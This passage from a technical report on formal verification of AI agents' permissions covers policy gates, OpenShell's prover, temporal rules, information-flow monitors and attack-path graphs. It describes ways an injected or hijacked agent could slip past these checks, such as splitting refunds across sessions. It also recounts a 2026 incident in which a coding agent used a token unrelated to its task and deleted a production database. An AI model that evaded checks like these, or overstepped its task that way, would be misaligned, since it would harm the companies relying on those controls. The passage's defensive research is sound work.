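Amazon offers a similar comparison for its cloud permissions in IAM Access Analyzer, a service built on Zelkova. The "no new access" check, introduced in 2023, compares an updated policy with the existing one and passes the update only if the existing policy already allows everything the update allows. If the update fails, the check identifies the statements that add access. This shows an engineer where to edit, though an example of a newly allowed request would make the consequences clearer. Customers can run the check automatically before they deploy a policy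 and block any update that fails.

The "existing" policy doesn't have to be in force. A company can write a reference policy that describes the most access it would accept, and compare every new policy with that. A related check tests whether a policy grants any action on a list of sensitive ones, which makes it an invariant in the sense used above. These checks cover the documents the customer supplies, so they don't show the combined effect of all the policies that apply to a request. Amazon's internal model of its authorization engine does show that effect. Amazon does not appear to have published separate timings for these checks, but Zelkova's response times suggest that they seldom delay a deployment.

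### Inclusion as a gate for an agent that asks for more

A deployment pipeline handles policy changes that engineers propose. An agent on a long task may also need a change, possibly in the middle of the night. Suppose a warehouse fire delays hundreds of orders, and an agent handling the complaints finds that a fair refund for one customer is $350, but the gateway blocks the call. The agent could stop until a manager approves the refund, or it could propose a new rule and continue if the company accepts it.

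If people have to review every proposal, they soon start clicking "allow" without reading, a problem NIST warns about. Inclusion checks can settle some proposals automatically, but not by comparing the proposed policy with the current one. The agent is asking for access that the current policy denies, so a "no new access" check would reject every useful proposal.

The gate has to compare the proposal with a wider boundary that a person approved in advance. The company might decide that nobody needs to be consulted as long as frozen orders stay closed and every refund above $500 has a manager's approval:

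```
boundary(r) = not frozen and
              (action != issue_refund or amount <= 500 or approved)
```

The agent proposes a rule that permits refunds of up to $350 in the employee's region. The gate adds the rule to the current policy and searches for a request that the merged policy allows and the boundary does not. It finds none, so the change passes without human review. If the agent instead proposes a rule that permits all refunds in the region, whether through carelessness or because of a planted delivery note, the solver returns an unapproved refund of $501 as a counterexample. The gate sends the proposal to a person with that request attached. The reviewer can then judge a specific payment that the rule would allow, which is easier than judging the rule itself. If the solver times out, the proposal should also go to a person, but without a counterexample.

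A proposal can also pass the gate without allowing the request that prompted it. If the agent proposes a rule that permits emails about frozen orders, F1 still overrides it, so the merged policy stays inside the boundary and the gate approves it. When the agent retries its email, the gateway refuses it again, and the agent may well repeat the proposal. The gate should therefore also check that the merged policy allows the original request. This is the sufficiency check with a single needed request.

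Because the gate tests the whole merged policy each time, no number of automatic approvals can take the agent outside the boundary. If the gate instead accepted any small increase, such as $50 above the current limit, an agent could reach any amount in steps. A proof that the boundary prohibits something also applies to every policy inside it, since those policies allow only what the boundary allows. For example, if the boundary never allows an unapproved refund above $500, neither does any policy inside it. This doesn't work for requirements that something be possible. The boundary here lets the agent read every order it can refund, but the company's current policy, which is inside the boundary, permits refunds on orders the agent can't read.

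Exceptions complicate the picture. If a person approves a proposal that goes beyond the boundary, the merged policy will fail every later check for the same old reason. The company can widen the boundary, or the gate can ignore access that the agent already has:

```
allow_merged(r) and not boundary(r) and not allow_current(r)
```

This search finds only new access outside the boundary. In either case, the agent must not be able to edit the boundary. Because the gate checks each request separately, it would not detect an agent making a thousand refunds of $350.

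### What NVIDIA's prover encodes

NVIDIA has built a gate of this general kind into the open-source OpenShell. NVIDIA (2026) describes four components. A sandbox isolates the agent and restricts its access to files and processes. A supervisor outside the sandbox is the enforcement point, and checks the agent's outgoing requests against the policy. A "gateway" manages sandboxes and their policies, but does not sit between the agent and its tools. A policy prover checks whether a policy's permissions stay within a ceiling that the organisation has defined.

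OpenShell's network rules concern programs and web requests, where the refund policy had tools and orders. In an example from NVIDIA's *Use Policy Advisor*, an agent proposes a rule that lets GitHub's command-line program write to the documentation folder of one code repository. As a condition on a request, the rule comes out roughly like this:

```
program = /usr/bin/gh and host = api.github.com and port = 443
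and method = PUT
and path starts with /repos/NVIDIA/OpenShell/contents/docs/
```

PUT is a web method for writing data. The supervisor can enforce the last two conditions only if it reads the content of the request. When a rule specifies only a host and a port, the supervisor lets the whole connection through without inspecting it.

In March 2026, Watson (2026) proposed a Python prototype of the prover in *feat(prover): add OpenShell Policy Prover (OPP)*. Watson then cut it down to two yes-or-no questions, dropping four advisory checks, such as one for overly permissive methods. A Rust version followed in April. *feat(prover): add native Rust policy prover with Z3 solver* (zredlined, 2026) describes how it works; zredlined is Watson's GitHub account.

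The first question is whether data can leave the sandbox. The prover searches for routes that the supervisor doesn't inspect, either because the rule names only a host and port or because a program uses a protocol that the inspection doesn't cover. It skips any host where inspection is in force. A "no" therefore doesn't prove that data can't leave, because an inspected connection can still carry data out if the policy permits writing to that host. The April version doesn't count this as a leak.

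The other question is whether the agent can write somewhere that the policy's author meant to be read-only. Here the policy alone is not enough to find the answer, so the prover also encodes what each program can do and what each credential permits. For a program p and a host h, the search in simplified form is:

```
meant_read_only(h) and can_reach(p, h)
and can_write(p) and credential_allows_writing(h)
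```

The solver might return the program git and the host GitHub as a solution. The policy's author wanted the agent only to read code, but the policy lets git connect to GitHub, git can upload as well as download, and the agent's access token allows uploads. None of these facts is a mistake on its own, and a reviewer would have to look them up in three places to see the problem, so a solver is useful here.

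The answer is only as reliable as the descriptions of the programs. If a description omits one of a program's abilities, the solver can't find a route that uses it. The April version came with descriptions of nine programs, including git, curl and node, and of one web service, GitHub. Node is hard to describe completely because it runs whatever JavaScript the agent writes. An operator can also mark a finding as an accepted risk. The prover matches these acceptances by question and host, so an acceptance meant for git would apparently also cover a different program that later reaches the same host.

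### How an OpenShell agent gets a new permission

When the supervisor blocks a request, the agent can read instructions on how to propose a rule and then submit a narrow one. In the first version, every proposal went to a person. zredlined's *feat* (2026) reports a demonstration in which Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, took about two minutes, including the human approval, to get permission to write a file to GitHub.

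Later in May, zredlined (2026) added the prover. OpenShell's gateway merges the proposed rule into the current policy and runs the prover on the difference. If there are no new findings, the gateway can approve the proposal in about one second. Otherwise the proposal waits for a reviewer, with the prover's evidence attached. The agent waits on an open connection without calling its language model, so a slow review uses no computation.

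The problem statement for OpenShell allows automatic approval only if the sandbox's operator has switched it on and the prover finds "no new tracked authority expansion". A rule that lets a blocked request through always adds some access, so "tracked" must refer only to the kinds of expansion that the prover looks for. One kind is access to link-local addresses, such as those that begin with 169.254. Cloud providers often run a service at these addresses that hands out credentials to programs on the machine. An agent that reached it could obtain credentials that OpenShell never issued and doesn't control.

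This test is less strict than inclusion in a boundary, because the gate stops only the dangers that the developers thought to list, rather than any access that nobody approved in advance. The list is easier to start with, because the operator doesn't have to write a boundary before the agent can do anything. But like any list of known dangers, it can miss some, and an agent that makes hundreds of proposals has many chances to propose one of those.

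Under the problem statement, the prover should also report what changed instead of giving a severity score. That seems right, since the same new access may be routine in one sandbox and alarming in another. A reviewer sees the proposed program, host, method and path, and a rationale. NVIDIA advises approving only when the structured rule matches the access the reviewer intends to grant. This matters because the rationale presumably comes from the agent, and a hijacked agent can write a convincing one. The reviewer may also be another AI model, and then approving the harder proposals again depends on a model's judgment.

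The one-second and two-minute figures come from the developers' descriptions of their code, not from benchmarks. The April version of the prover came with seven tests and no timings. There appear to be no published figures on how many proposals pass automatically in real use, how often the prover raises a false alarm, or whether reviewers who see a counterexample make better decisions than those who see only the rule. The last would be especially useful to know because the case for the gate depends partly on it.

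### From a list of dangers to a ceiling, and to Cedar

NVIDIA's later descriptions are closer to inclusion. In September Watson (2026), in *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents*, presented Amazon's proofs about its cloud policies as earlier work on the same problem, and introduced the method with a "containment query", which is another name for an inclusion check. More specialised questions, in Watson's phrase, are "just more formulas". By October NVIDIA was describing the prover in terms of a ceiling. With `ceiling(r)` for the access that the organisation accepts, the search has the same form as the one for the refund agent's boundary:

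```
allow(r) and not ceiling(r)
```

According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell* page, verification either proves that the modelled permissions stay within the operator's boundary or finds a concrete action that exceeds it. These permissions include any that outside service providers contribute, which someone reading only the operator's own rules would miss. NVIDIA reasonably presents the result as evidence for human and AI reviewers. Watson likewise writes of a proof over the "policy definition", so the proof covers what the policy and the descriptions permit, regardless of what the agent then does.

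OpenShell's policies were originally written in YAML, a general format for configuration files, and NVIDIA's developers had to write their own translation into logic. In November, Raman announced a move to Cedar in *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (2026) and gave three reasons: Cedar makes comparing policies decidable, it is an open industry standard, and it could eventually support temporal policies, which are rules about what happens over time.

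Decidability is the most important of these for a gate, because whenever a comparison ends in "unknown", a person has to review a proposal that may be harmless. An error in a home-made translation could make the gate approve something it should have stopped, and Cedar's proved translation guards against that. As for the open standard, the CNCF, a foundation that hosts open-source cloud software, accepted Cedar as an early-stage project in October 2025. NVIDIA has since donated OpenShell to the same foundation.

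The move still requires somebody to describe what git can do and what a GitHub token permits, and the proof about Cedar's translation does not cover those descriptions. When announcing the work, Raman listed both the prover and the temporal policies as still to come.

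## Rules that depend on time and on earlier actions

A decision point that evaluates each request separately cannot distinguish a first refund from a thirtieth. Suppose a customer keeps writing that a $200 refund never arrived, and the agent issues it again each time. After thirty refunds on one order, the company has paid $6,000. P1's limit of $200 applies to each refund separately, so the gateway allows them all, and the company's proof about large refunds still holds. An attacker could exploit this with a delivery note that requests thirty small refunds instead of one large one. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes such attacks as harmful sequences of "individually ordinary tool calls".

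The obvious repair is a counter. The order system could add up the unapproved refunds on each order and pass the total to the decision point as an attribute, `spent`. A new rule compares it with the limit:

- **F2** forbids an unapproved refund when `spent` plus the amount is above $200.

F2 stops the second refund if `spent` is up to date. But as with any total the application computes, a solver that examines single requests can check only the comparison, not whether the total rises after each payment. If the order system updates its totals overnight, all thirty refunds can still go through in one afternoon. F2 is a history-dependent rule, meaning its result depends on the agent's earlier actions. A proof about such a rule has to cover how each action changes the data the system stores.

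### From single requests to sequences

A state machine describes this memory with a set of states, a starting state, and steps from one state to another. For a single order, the state could consist of `spent`, whether a manager has approved further refunds, and whether the order is frozen. An allowed refund without approval is a step that adds the refund's amount to `spent`.

The company can prove that the total never exceeds $200 with the same kind of solver as before and two queries, where `spent'` is the total after the step:

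```
start:   spent = 0 and spent > 200

step:    spent <= 200 and action = issue_refund and not approved
         and allow(r) and spent' = spent + amount and spent' > 200
```

With F2 in the policy, neither query has a solution. The total starts within the limit and no allowed refund pushes it over, so by induction it stays within the limit after any number of refunds. Without F2, the solver might return a total of $200 and a further refund of $1 as a solution to the step query. The counterexample is now a sequence of requests, a $200 refund followed by a $1 refund.

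However, this proof covers only `spent`, which may differ from the amount paid. P1 also permits a refund of −$1,000. If the payment system rejects that refund but the counter includes it, `spent` falls to −$1,000, which leaves room for six refunds of $200. The customer then receives $1,200, even though the proved statement remains true throughout.

Other requirements concern the order of events, or something that must happen later. Temporal logic adds operators for these. In computation tree logic (CTL), a common version, A means "on every path the system can take" and E means "on some path". The letters G, F, X and U stand for "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". The company might write:

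```
AG (spent <= 200)
A [ not issue_refund  U  read_order ]
AG (complaint_open implies AF complaint_closed)
AG AF queue_empty
```

The top line is a "never" property, which requires that the total never exceed $200. The next line forbids refunds until the agent has read the order, and requires the agent to read it at some point. The line about complaints requires every open complaint to close eventually. The last line is an "always eventually" property, which requires the agent to empty its queue again and again for as long as it runs.

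A gateway can enforce a "never" property by refusing the call that would break it. It can't enforce an "eventually" property this way, such as a rule that every complaint is eventually closed, because an open complaint may still close tomorrow, and refusing calls doesn't close complaints. *Real-time Policy Enforcement with Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, by Hublet, Basin and Krstić, studies enforcers that can cause actions as well as suppress them. With a 24-hour deadline, for instance, such an enforcer could pass an open complaint to a manager shortly before time runs out.

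In standard temporal logic, a system either satisfies a rule or doesn't. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) also describes a probabilistic version, which can express a rule such as "a complaint is closed with a probability of at least 0.99". Checking such a rule requires probabilities for the language model's choices, and nobody has reliable ones for how the model will respond to emails it hasn't yet received.

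### Model checking and the number of states

A model checker takes a state machine and a temporal property, and works through every state the machine can reach. If the property fails, the checker returns the steps that lead to the failure. Unlike proof by induction, model checking doesn't require anyone to find a statement that every step preserves.

The main cost is the number of states. In whole dollars, a total between $0 and $200 has 201 possible values. The approval and the freeze each double that, so one order has 804 states. Two orders have 646,416, and ten have more than 10^29. Parallel calls make matters worse, because ten calls that run at once can finish in more than three million different orders. (AWS's Greenlight, a tool for drafting policies, also searches over orders of tool calls.)

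Engineers therefore make the model smaller. F2 never compares two orders, so a model with one order is enough to check it. A rule that caps an employee's refunds across all orders needs a larger model. Engineers can also merge states, for example by replacing the exact total with "within the limit" and "over the limit". If the merged model includes every behaviour of the original, a "never" property proved for the merged model also holds for the original, but merging can cause false alarms. It would here, because "within the limit" doesn't show whether another $50 would exceed the limit.

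### A zero-trust network with clocks

Some rules depend on how much time has passed, such as "check the user again after fifteen minutes". A timed automaton, which is a state machine with clocks, can model these rules. Its clocks all run at the same speed, and a step from one location to another can reset a clock to zero. A guard is a condition, such as x = 15 for a clock x, that must hold before the automaton can take a step. A location can also limit how long the automaton stays there. When one automaton sends `request!`, another takes its matching `request?` step at the same moment. Clocks have infinitely many possible values, but guards compare them only with fixed whole numbers, so a model checker can group the values into finitely many classes.

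UPPAAL is a model checker for timed automata. *Policy Design in Zero-Trust Distributed Networks* (Sandjaja, Majeed and colleagues, 2025) uses it to model a user, a decision point and a policy engine. The decision point reauthenticates the user after granting access. The policy engine refuses access if someone has altered the policy without leaving a log entry, and also checks for changes made since the request arrived. The sketch below follows this description. The location names, the fifteen-minute limit and the editor, who tampers with the policy, are additions for illustration.

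```
User
  Idle        -- request! -->                  Waiting
  Waiting     -- grant? -->                    Using
  Waiting     -- deny? -->                     Idle
  Using       -- recheck? -->                  Waiting

Decision point
  Ready       -- request? -->                  Checking
  Checking    -- check! -->                    Asked
  Asked       -- valid? -->                    Granting
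  Asked       -- invalid? -->                  Refusing
  Granting    -- grant!, x := 0 -->            Open   (while x <= 15)
  Refusing    -- deny! -->                     Ready
  Open        -- if x = 15: recheck! -->       Checking

Policy engine
  Resting     -- check? -->                    Inspecting
  Inspecting  -- if not unlogged: valid! -->   Resting
  Inspecting  -- if unlogged: invalid! -->     Resting

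Editor
  Honest      -- unlogged := true, y := 0 -->  Tampered
```

Clock x measures the time since the last grant, and clock y measures the time since the tampering. No time passes between a request and its answer. The variable `unlogged` becomes true when the editor changes the policy without a log entry.

A natural first query is whether a user can ever have access under an altered policy. In this model the answer is yes. The engine approves the user, the editor alters the policy a minute later, and the user stays connected until the next check. The model can meet a weaker requirement, and it should also answer every request. In UPPAAL's notation, where `A[]` means AG and `-->` means "always leads to", the two queries are:

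```
A[] ((User.Using and unlogged) imply y <= 15)
User.Waiting --> (User.Using or User.Idle)
```

Both properties hold. Access lasts at most fifteen minutes after the tampering, and every wait ends with access granted or refused. Fifteen minutes is still a long time for an agent, and the engineer can see from the query which number to reduce.

Sandjaja and colleagues report no queries of this kind. The only result they give is that their model has no deadlock, a state with no next step, because re-authentication is always possible. This is a sensible check of the diagram but weak evidence about security. If the engine in the sketch always sent `valid!`, even after tampering, the model would still be free of deadlock, and users would keep their access indefinitely. The case study also covers how the network handles a policy, not the rules inside it, so it could not reveal a mistake like the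 one in P3. Its conclusion that the exercise shows that verifying policies is feasible goes further than the result supports.

The same paper includes a timing trial with four agents. Two agents searched for and counted keywords on web pages, and the other two looked up companies and their officers. Before each request, the server checked whether the user's role was "administrator" or "normal user", a role that users selected for themselves. Sandjaja and colleagues sent 50 requests to each agent, repeated this three times, and found similar average check times for all four. The trial suggests that looking up a role adds little delay. It did not involve formal verification, so it does not show how long UPPAAL takes or how that time grows with the size of the network.

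### Rules that read the agent's history

For AI agents, most work on history-dependent rules concerns enforcement at run time. In August 2026 AWS released Dogwood, a language that extends Cedar with conditions on an agent's earlier calls. The conditions can test whether an event happened within a time window, count events, or add up amounts. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* gives the example of a budget that forbids transfers once their total over five minutes reaches $3,000. If an agent makes transfers of $1,000, the first two go through and the third fails. The same kind of condition can replace the order system's counter in F2:

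```
forbid issue_refund
when not approved
and  sum(amount of unapproved refund requests on this order
         within 24h, including this one) > 200
```

A Dogwood rule can reach a different decision depending on whether it adds up requests or responses. Dogwood records both the request and, once the tool has finished, the response. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes an agent that sends three transfers of $2,000 at once, under a cap of $5,000. A rule that adds up responses allows all three, because none has finished when the others arrive, while a rule that adds up requests denies the third.

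A more serious gap for the refund agent is that the history covers only one session, and the caller supplies the session's identifier. If the agent can start new sessions, it can issue a $200 refund in each one. AWS warns that session limits are not a security control against a caller that does this. AWS's *Temporal policies* also lists a maximum time window of 24 hours, so even within one session the agent could refund $200 a day.

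InfoQ reports that Cedar's analysis tools don't support temporal conditions, which is why AWS made Dogwood a separate language. A company that adds the refund budget can still use those tools on its ordinary Cedar rules, but not on the complete set of policies. The temporal policies planned for OpenShell will presumably have the same limitation.

*Sapien* (2026) describes the permitted sequences of calls with regular expressions, a notation for text patterns. It allows a call only if the earlier calls and the new one together form the start of a permitted sequence. The expressions can carry data between steps, so a policy can require that a refund apply to the same order the agent has just read. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) compares systems including Agent-C, which uses an SMT solver to constrain the calls a model generates,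 and VIGIL, which checks the order of calls and how values pass between them.

In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) used Lean to write both the policies and the program that checks them. Their rules can refer to the preceding event, to any earlier event, or to a condition that has held since some event. They proved that, for every policy and every history, the checker's answer agrees with a separate definition of these operators in temporal logic. The checker also blocks a call if any relevant rule produces an error, whereas Cedar skips the faulty rule.

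LeanGuard handles parallel calls more carefully too. P2 permits refunds that a manager approved, but it does not stop the agent from using one approval twice. A rule requiring that no refund has finished since the approval would still allow two simultaneous refunds. LeanGuard records a reservation before it runs the tool, so the approval is already used up when the second request arrives. If the outcome is unknown, perhaps because the connection dropped, the reservation stays in place.

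Sankar and colleagues tested five Qwen models with 45 rules on τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks. Without the checker, the models made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed the company's records. With it, they made none, and task completion fell only from 72.7% to 70.9% when the checker explained its refusals. On DTap, a benchmark of attacks, the success rate of direct prompt injections fell from 57.9% to 5.9%. But the policy there allowed agents only to read, and their success on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. A policy that forbids most useful work will also stop most attacks, so the results on telecom tasks, which rarely require changing anything, are more informative. There, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4% with almost no loss of legitimate work.

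LeanGuard's theorem guarantees that the checker applies the rules correctly, but not that the rules are right. If the policy had no limit on repeated refunds, the checker would allow all thirty.

### Tether: following data from file to file

The support agent's tools have named arguments, so a gateway can see which order a call affects. A coding agent often works through a command line instead, where a single command can run a script that reads, copies and uploads files. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, built a system for such agents and proved properties of its policy over sequences of any length. Their example starts with a confidential inventory of servers and a harmless status report:

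| The agent's command | Label on the report afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Upload the report | Public | Allow |
| Copy the inventory over the report | Sensitive | Allow |
| Upload the report again | Sensitive | Deny |

The two upload commands are identical except for the actions that preceded them. Tether records this history as labels on files. Each label has two parts: a confidentiality level (Public, Internal, Sensitive or Secret, in increasing order) and a trust level (Trusted or Untrusted). When data from two sources mixes, the result takes the more restrictive value of each part, an operation known in mathematics as the join of a lattice. For example, combining a public, untrusted web page with a sensitive, trusted file produces sensitive, untrusted data.

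Tether's complete state consists of the labels on all files and other resources, a label for what the agent has taken into its context (its "taint"), and the agent's privilege level, which is either user or administrator. Eleven abstract actions can change this state or send data out. Simplified, the main ones work like this:

```
read(file):        taint       := taint join label(file)
write(file):       label(file) := label(file) join taint
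copy(from, to):    label(to)   := label(from) join label of to's folder
delete(file):      label(file) := lowest label
upload(file, host):  no change
```

Reading a sensitive file gives the agent a sensitive label, which everything it writes afterwards inherits. Copying a file doesn't have this effect, because the contents never reach the language model. The agent can therefore move confidential files around and still upload an unrelated report. None of the eleven actions lowers the agent's label, so reading one sensitive file restricts the agent for the rest of the run. The designers left out an action for declassifying data because their policy didn't need one, though they could add it.

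A Tether rule names an action and a condition, and allows the action if the condition holds and denies it otherwise. The rule for uploads looks roughly like this:

```
on upload(file, host)
if (taint join label(file)) is Public, or host is approved
then allow else deny
```

As in Cedar, one denial overrides any number of permissions. A policy can also `require` another policy, in which case both must allow the action. The benchmark policy has 24 rules but doesn't use default deny, so any action that the rules don't cover is allowed.

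Tether still has to find out what a command does, so a component named Isolate runs the command on a temporary copy of the file system, records its system calls, and holds its network requests at a proxy. Tether makes the changes permanent if the policy allows every action, and discards them otherwise. When a script reads one file and then writes another, the system calls don't show whether the second file contains data from the first. Isolate assumes it does and gives the second file the first one's label.

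Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy language in Lean and proved four general properties of it. Adding permissive rules can't cancel an existing denial, nothing can bypass a required policy, the order of the rules doesn't matter, and a denied action leaves the labels unchanged. They then proved that seven statements about the benchmark policy hold after any number of allowed actions. For example, secret data never enters the agent's context, and an agent that has seen sensitive or untrusted data can't gain administrator privileges. A language model wrote the proofs and Lean checked them, so a mistake by the model could not produce a false theorem.

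The argument about secret data is an example of such a proof. Only two actions can raise the agent's taint, reading a resource and receiving data from the network, and the policy denies both if the label is Secret. The agent can't evade this rule by first copying the secret into a harmless-looking file, because every copy keeps the Secret label. Lean checks that each of the eleven actions preserves the property, so by induction it holds for every sequence of actions, without listing any states.

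Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks in which agents do software work, sometimes with a hidden harmful task. For comparison, they tested Auto Mode in Anthropic's Claude Code, where a language model reviews the commands, both with and without Tether's policy.

| Monitor | Attacks blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
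| Auto Mode, default rules | 315 of 344 (91.6%) | 155 of 1,590 (9.7%) |
| Auto Mode, given Tether's policy | 307 of 344 (89.2%) | 55 of 1,590 (3.5%) |

Tether's perfect score covers only the runs in which it can model every action. Among the other runs that could be replayed, 28.2% on one benchmark and 22.1% on the other required a judgement about content, such as whether an edit to a permitted file was malicious. No rule about data flow would catch those attacks. The designers also refined the policy on the benchmark's own runs, so it may block a higher share of harmless runs on new tasks. Of the 74 false alarms, 50 came from edits to protected files that the task hadn't requested, 7 from contact with undeclared hosts, and 17 from reads of confidential files. For instance, a search through every file on the machine counts as reading the confidential ones.

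The threat model assumes that an attacker may control the agent completely, know the policy and run any command, but can't alter the monitor or escape the sandbox. The guarantee also depends on Isolate recognising every relevant action, because the proofs start from the actions that it reports. In a trial, an AI attacker's success rate fell from 40% against an early version, which missed hard links (a second name for the same file), to zero after two rounds of repairs. That is encouraging, but the trial had only ten tasks in a small artificial environment, so it is weaker evidence than the proofs.

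Sistla and colleagues describe Cedar and OpenShell as stateless, and Dogwood as able to follow data only through a fixed number of copies. Tether can follow data through any number of copies, but its labels record where data came from and not how often something happened, so limits on the number of actions are left to future work. Tether would need a new kind of state to stop the thirty refunds, which Dogwood can already stop, though without Tether's proofs about the whole policy.

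### Checking a plan before it runs

Tether can't enforce rules that require something to happen eventually either, because it monitors a run that is still in progress. AWS plans to add such rules to Dogwood. If an agent writes its whole plan in advance, however, a model checker can test the plan against these rules before the agent makes its first call.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that use CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design against prompt injection. In CaMeL, one language model writes a plan as a short Python program without seeing any untrusted text. A second model reads the untrusted text but can't use tools. CaMeLoT turns the program into a state machine with one state for each point in the plan, and marks which values came from untrusted sources. It treats each loop as an unrestricted choice between repeating and exiting, so the number of states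 stays finite however often the loop runs. This method covers every possible run but can also block a safe plan.

Suppose the plan is to read a chat channel, extract Bob's address from the messages, and send Bob a note. The policy allows the agent to send messages only to trusted recipients. The model checker nuXmv returns the path on which the address comes from the chat, where anyone could have planted it. CaMeLoT describes this path to the planning model and requests a new plan.

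In one experiment, Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven rules for an agent that handles security alerts. One requires approval before the agent disconnects a computer, and another requires that every incident ticket eventually be resolved or passed on. They then tested seven unsafe plans, each designed to break a specific rule. CaMeLoT caught all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. This confirms that the translation works but shows little about how often real plans go wrong. In a separate comparison, CaMeLoT could express 22 of CaMeL's 28 existing policies. Most of the other six depended on facts known only during the run, such as who can read a shared file.

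The support agent has no such plan, because it chooses each call after reading the result of the previous one. It could write a plan for each complaint, but would have to write a new one whenever a customer's reply changed the task. A proof that the old plan eventually resolves the complaint wouldn't apply to the new one.

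## Access gained by combining network paths, credentials and delegation

Different people usually write the policies in a network, and a proof about one policy doesn't cover the others. The network team decides which machines can connect, database owners decide which credentials to accept, and whoever runs the gateway decides which tools an agent may call. Even if each policy works as its author intended, together they can give an agent access that nobody meant to allow.

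### Three correct policies and an open database

Suppose the support agent also writes a weekly report on delivery times. It is allowed to log in to a reporting server, host A, to run the statistics. A nightly program on A copies figures from database B, which also holds customers' payment details. The program's password for B is in a file on A. The network lets A connect to B because the nightly program needs the connection, and B's policy accepts anyone who presents the password. The agent can therefore log in to A, read the file and open B.

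None of these policies mentions both the agent and B, so the problem appears only when someone combines them. The combined facts form a graph, with machines, credentials and databases as nodes and permissions as edges. A few rules then derive new facts from old ones:

```
runs_on(agent, h2)  if  runs_on(agent, h1) and connects(h1, h2)
                        and may_log_in(agent, h2)
holds(agent, c)     if  runs_on(agent, h) and stored_on(c, h)
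can_open(agent, d)  if  runs_on(agent, h) and connects(h, d)
                        and holds(agent, c) and accepts(d, c)
```

A program starts from the agent's machine and applies the rules until they produce nothing new. It always finishes, because the number of machines, credentials and databases is finite. The result is everything the agent can reach, so B is isolated from the agent if `can_open(agent, B)` isn't in it.

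Before anyone wrote the nightly program, the password wasn't on A, and the company could have proved that B was isolated. Saving the password there adds a single edge, `stored_on(password, A)`, and the rest follows:

```
runs_on(agent, A)        the agent may log in to A
holds(agent, password)   A stores the password
can_open(agent, B)       A connects to B, and B accepts the password
```

The engineer who saved the password didn't edit a policy, so comparing the old and new policies would show that they are equivalent. The company has to repeat the isolation check whenever a fact in the graph changes. The rules can also cause false alarms. For instance, `stored_on` ignores file permissions, so the program would report this path even if the agent's account on A couldn't read the file.

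### Verifying the network's own rules

Whether one machine can connect to another is often a hard question in itself. Segmentation rules divide a network into zones and restrict the traffic between them, but a connection may cross several firewalls and routing tables on its way. A verifier can use the same method as for a policy, with the packet as the unknown. To prove that the support zone can't reach B, it searches for an exception:

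```
source in support_zone and destination = B
and some route exists on which every device forwards the packet
```

If the search finds nothing, the isolation holds for every address in the zone and every port.

Amazon's Tiros answers such questions for cloud networks. According to *Reachability Analysis for AWS-based Networks*, it models all of AWS's networking and scales to hundreds of thousands of machines, routers and firewall rules. Another Amazon tool, VPC Reachability Analyzer, uses an SMT solver. *Debugging Network Reachability with Blocked Paths*, by Bayless, Backes and colleagues, explains that when no route exists, the tool returns a route that would work if certain settings were different. Amazon built this for engineers whose connections fail, but it would also help a security team see how few settings would have to change for an agent to reach B.

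Kubernetes is a system that runs packaged programs called containers across many machines. Because containers are frequently created and removed, its network policies refer to labels instead of fixed addresses, as in "containers labelled `support-agent` may connect to those labelled `reports`". Kubernetes accepts all traffic to a container unless a policy applies to it, which is the opposite of default deny. *Cilium and VDM* (2024), a paper on analysing such policies, describes two earlier verifiers. Verikube uses an SMT solver, and the other stores the permitted connections as a matrix and rechecks only what a configuration change affects.

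These checks can be very fast. *VERCEL* (2024) reports a verifier that checked about 74% of rule updates within 250 microseconds on a network with about 124.7 million rules. Verifying the protocols that choose routes takes longer, because routes change when links fail. *CB-VER* (2026) took 0.4 seconds to verify each of two properties of a small example school network, and another 8 milliseconds to show that the network's machines could still reach each other after any single link failed.

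### Adding identities and tools

The agent needs to reach the payment service to issue refunds, so a network verifier will correctly report that it can. What the agent can do there depends on the credential it presents. To include this in the graph, a company has to match names across systems, because the network team may identify a server by its address, while the identity system lists it as an account and the gateway lists it as a tool. The company also has to find out where credentials are stored and what each one permits. OpenShell's prover combines such facts for a single sandbox, but this graph has to cover every machine the agent can reach.

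Some permissions add edges to the graph. *TAC* (2023), a study of how attackers gain privileges in cloud systems, draws on AWS's list of more than 14,000 operations. An account that may attach policies to itself can request more access. One that may add users to groups can join a group and inherit its permissions, and one that may create access keys for other users can act as them. A rule for the last case would be:

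```
holds(agent, key_of(u))  if  may_create_key(agent, u)
```

*CloudLens* (2024) treats such attacks as a planning problem, in which a program searches for a sequence of actions that achieves a goal such as stealing data. Finding such a sequence is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. The reachability rules above are much easier to compute because new facts never cancel old ones. In CloudLens, by contrast, an identity can take on only one role in a given plan, and planning is often hard when one step can rule out another.

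### The database deletion of April 2026

On 24 April 2026 Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described the events in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which he wrote while the data was still missing. The agent was working on a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it encountered a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider.

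The agent searched for a token that would let it delete the volume, found one in a file unrelated to the task, and sent a single `volumeDelete` request. The deletion took nine seconds and removed both the production data on the volume and Railway's backups of it. Railway later recovered the data, according to the company's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

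Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and didn't know that it could also delete volumes. The two accounts disagree about whether a safer token was available. Crane writes that Railway's tokens couldn't be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that Crane's token had account-wide access, the broadest level, and that Railway also offered tokens for a single project or environment, although its website didn't make the choice obvious. A token limited to staging should have prevented the deletion. But the domain work may well have required a production token, which could presumably still have deleted the volume, and Abdelwahab doesn't mention a token that could only edit domains.

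A search of the combined graph would have found the path:

```
runs_on(agent, developer_machine)
and stored_on(token, developer_machine)
and connects(developer_machine, Railway)
and accepts(Railway, token, volumeDelete, production)
```

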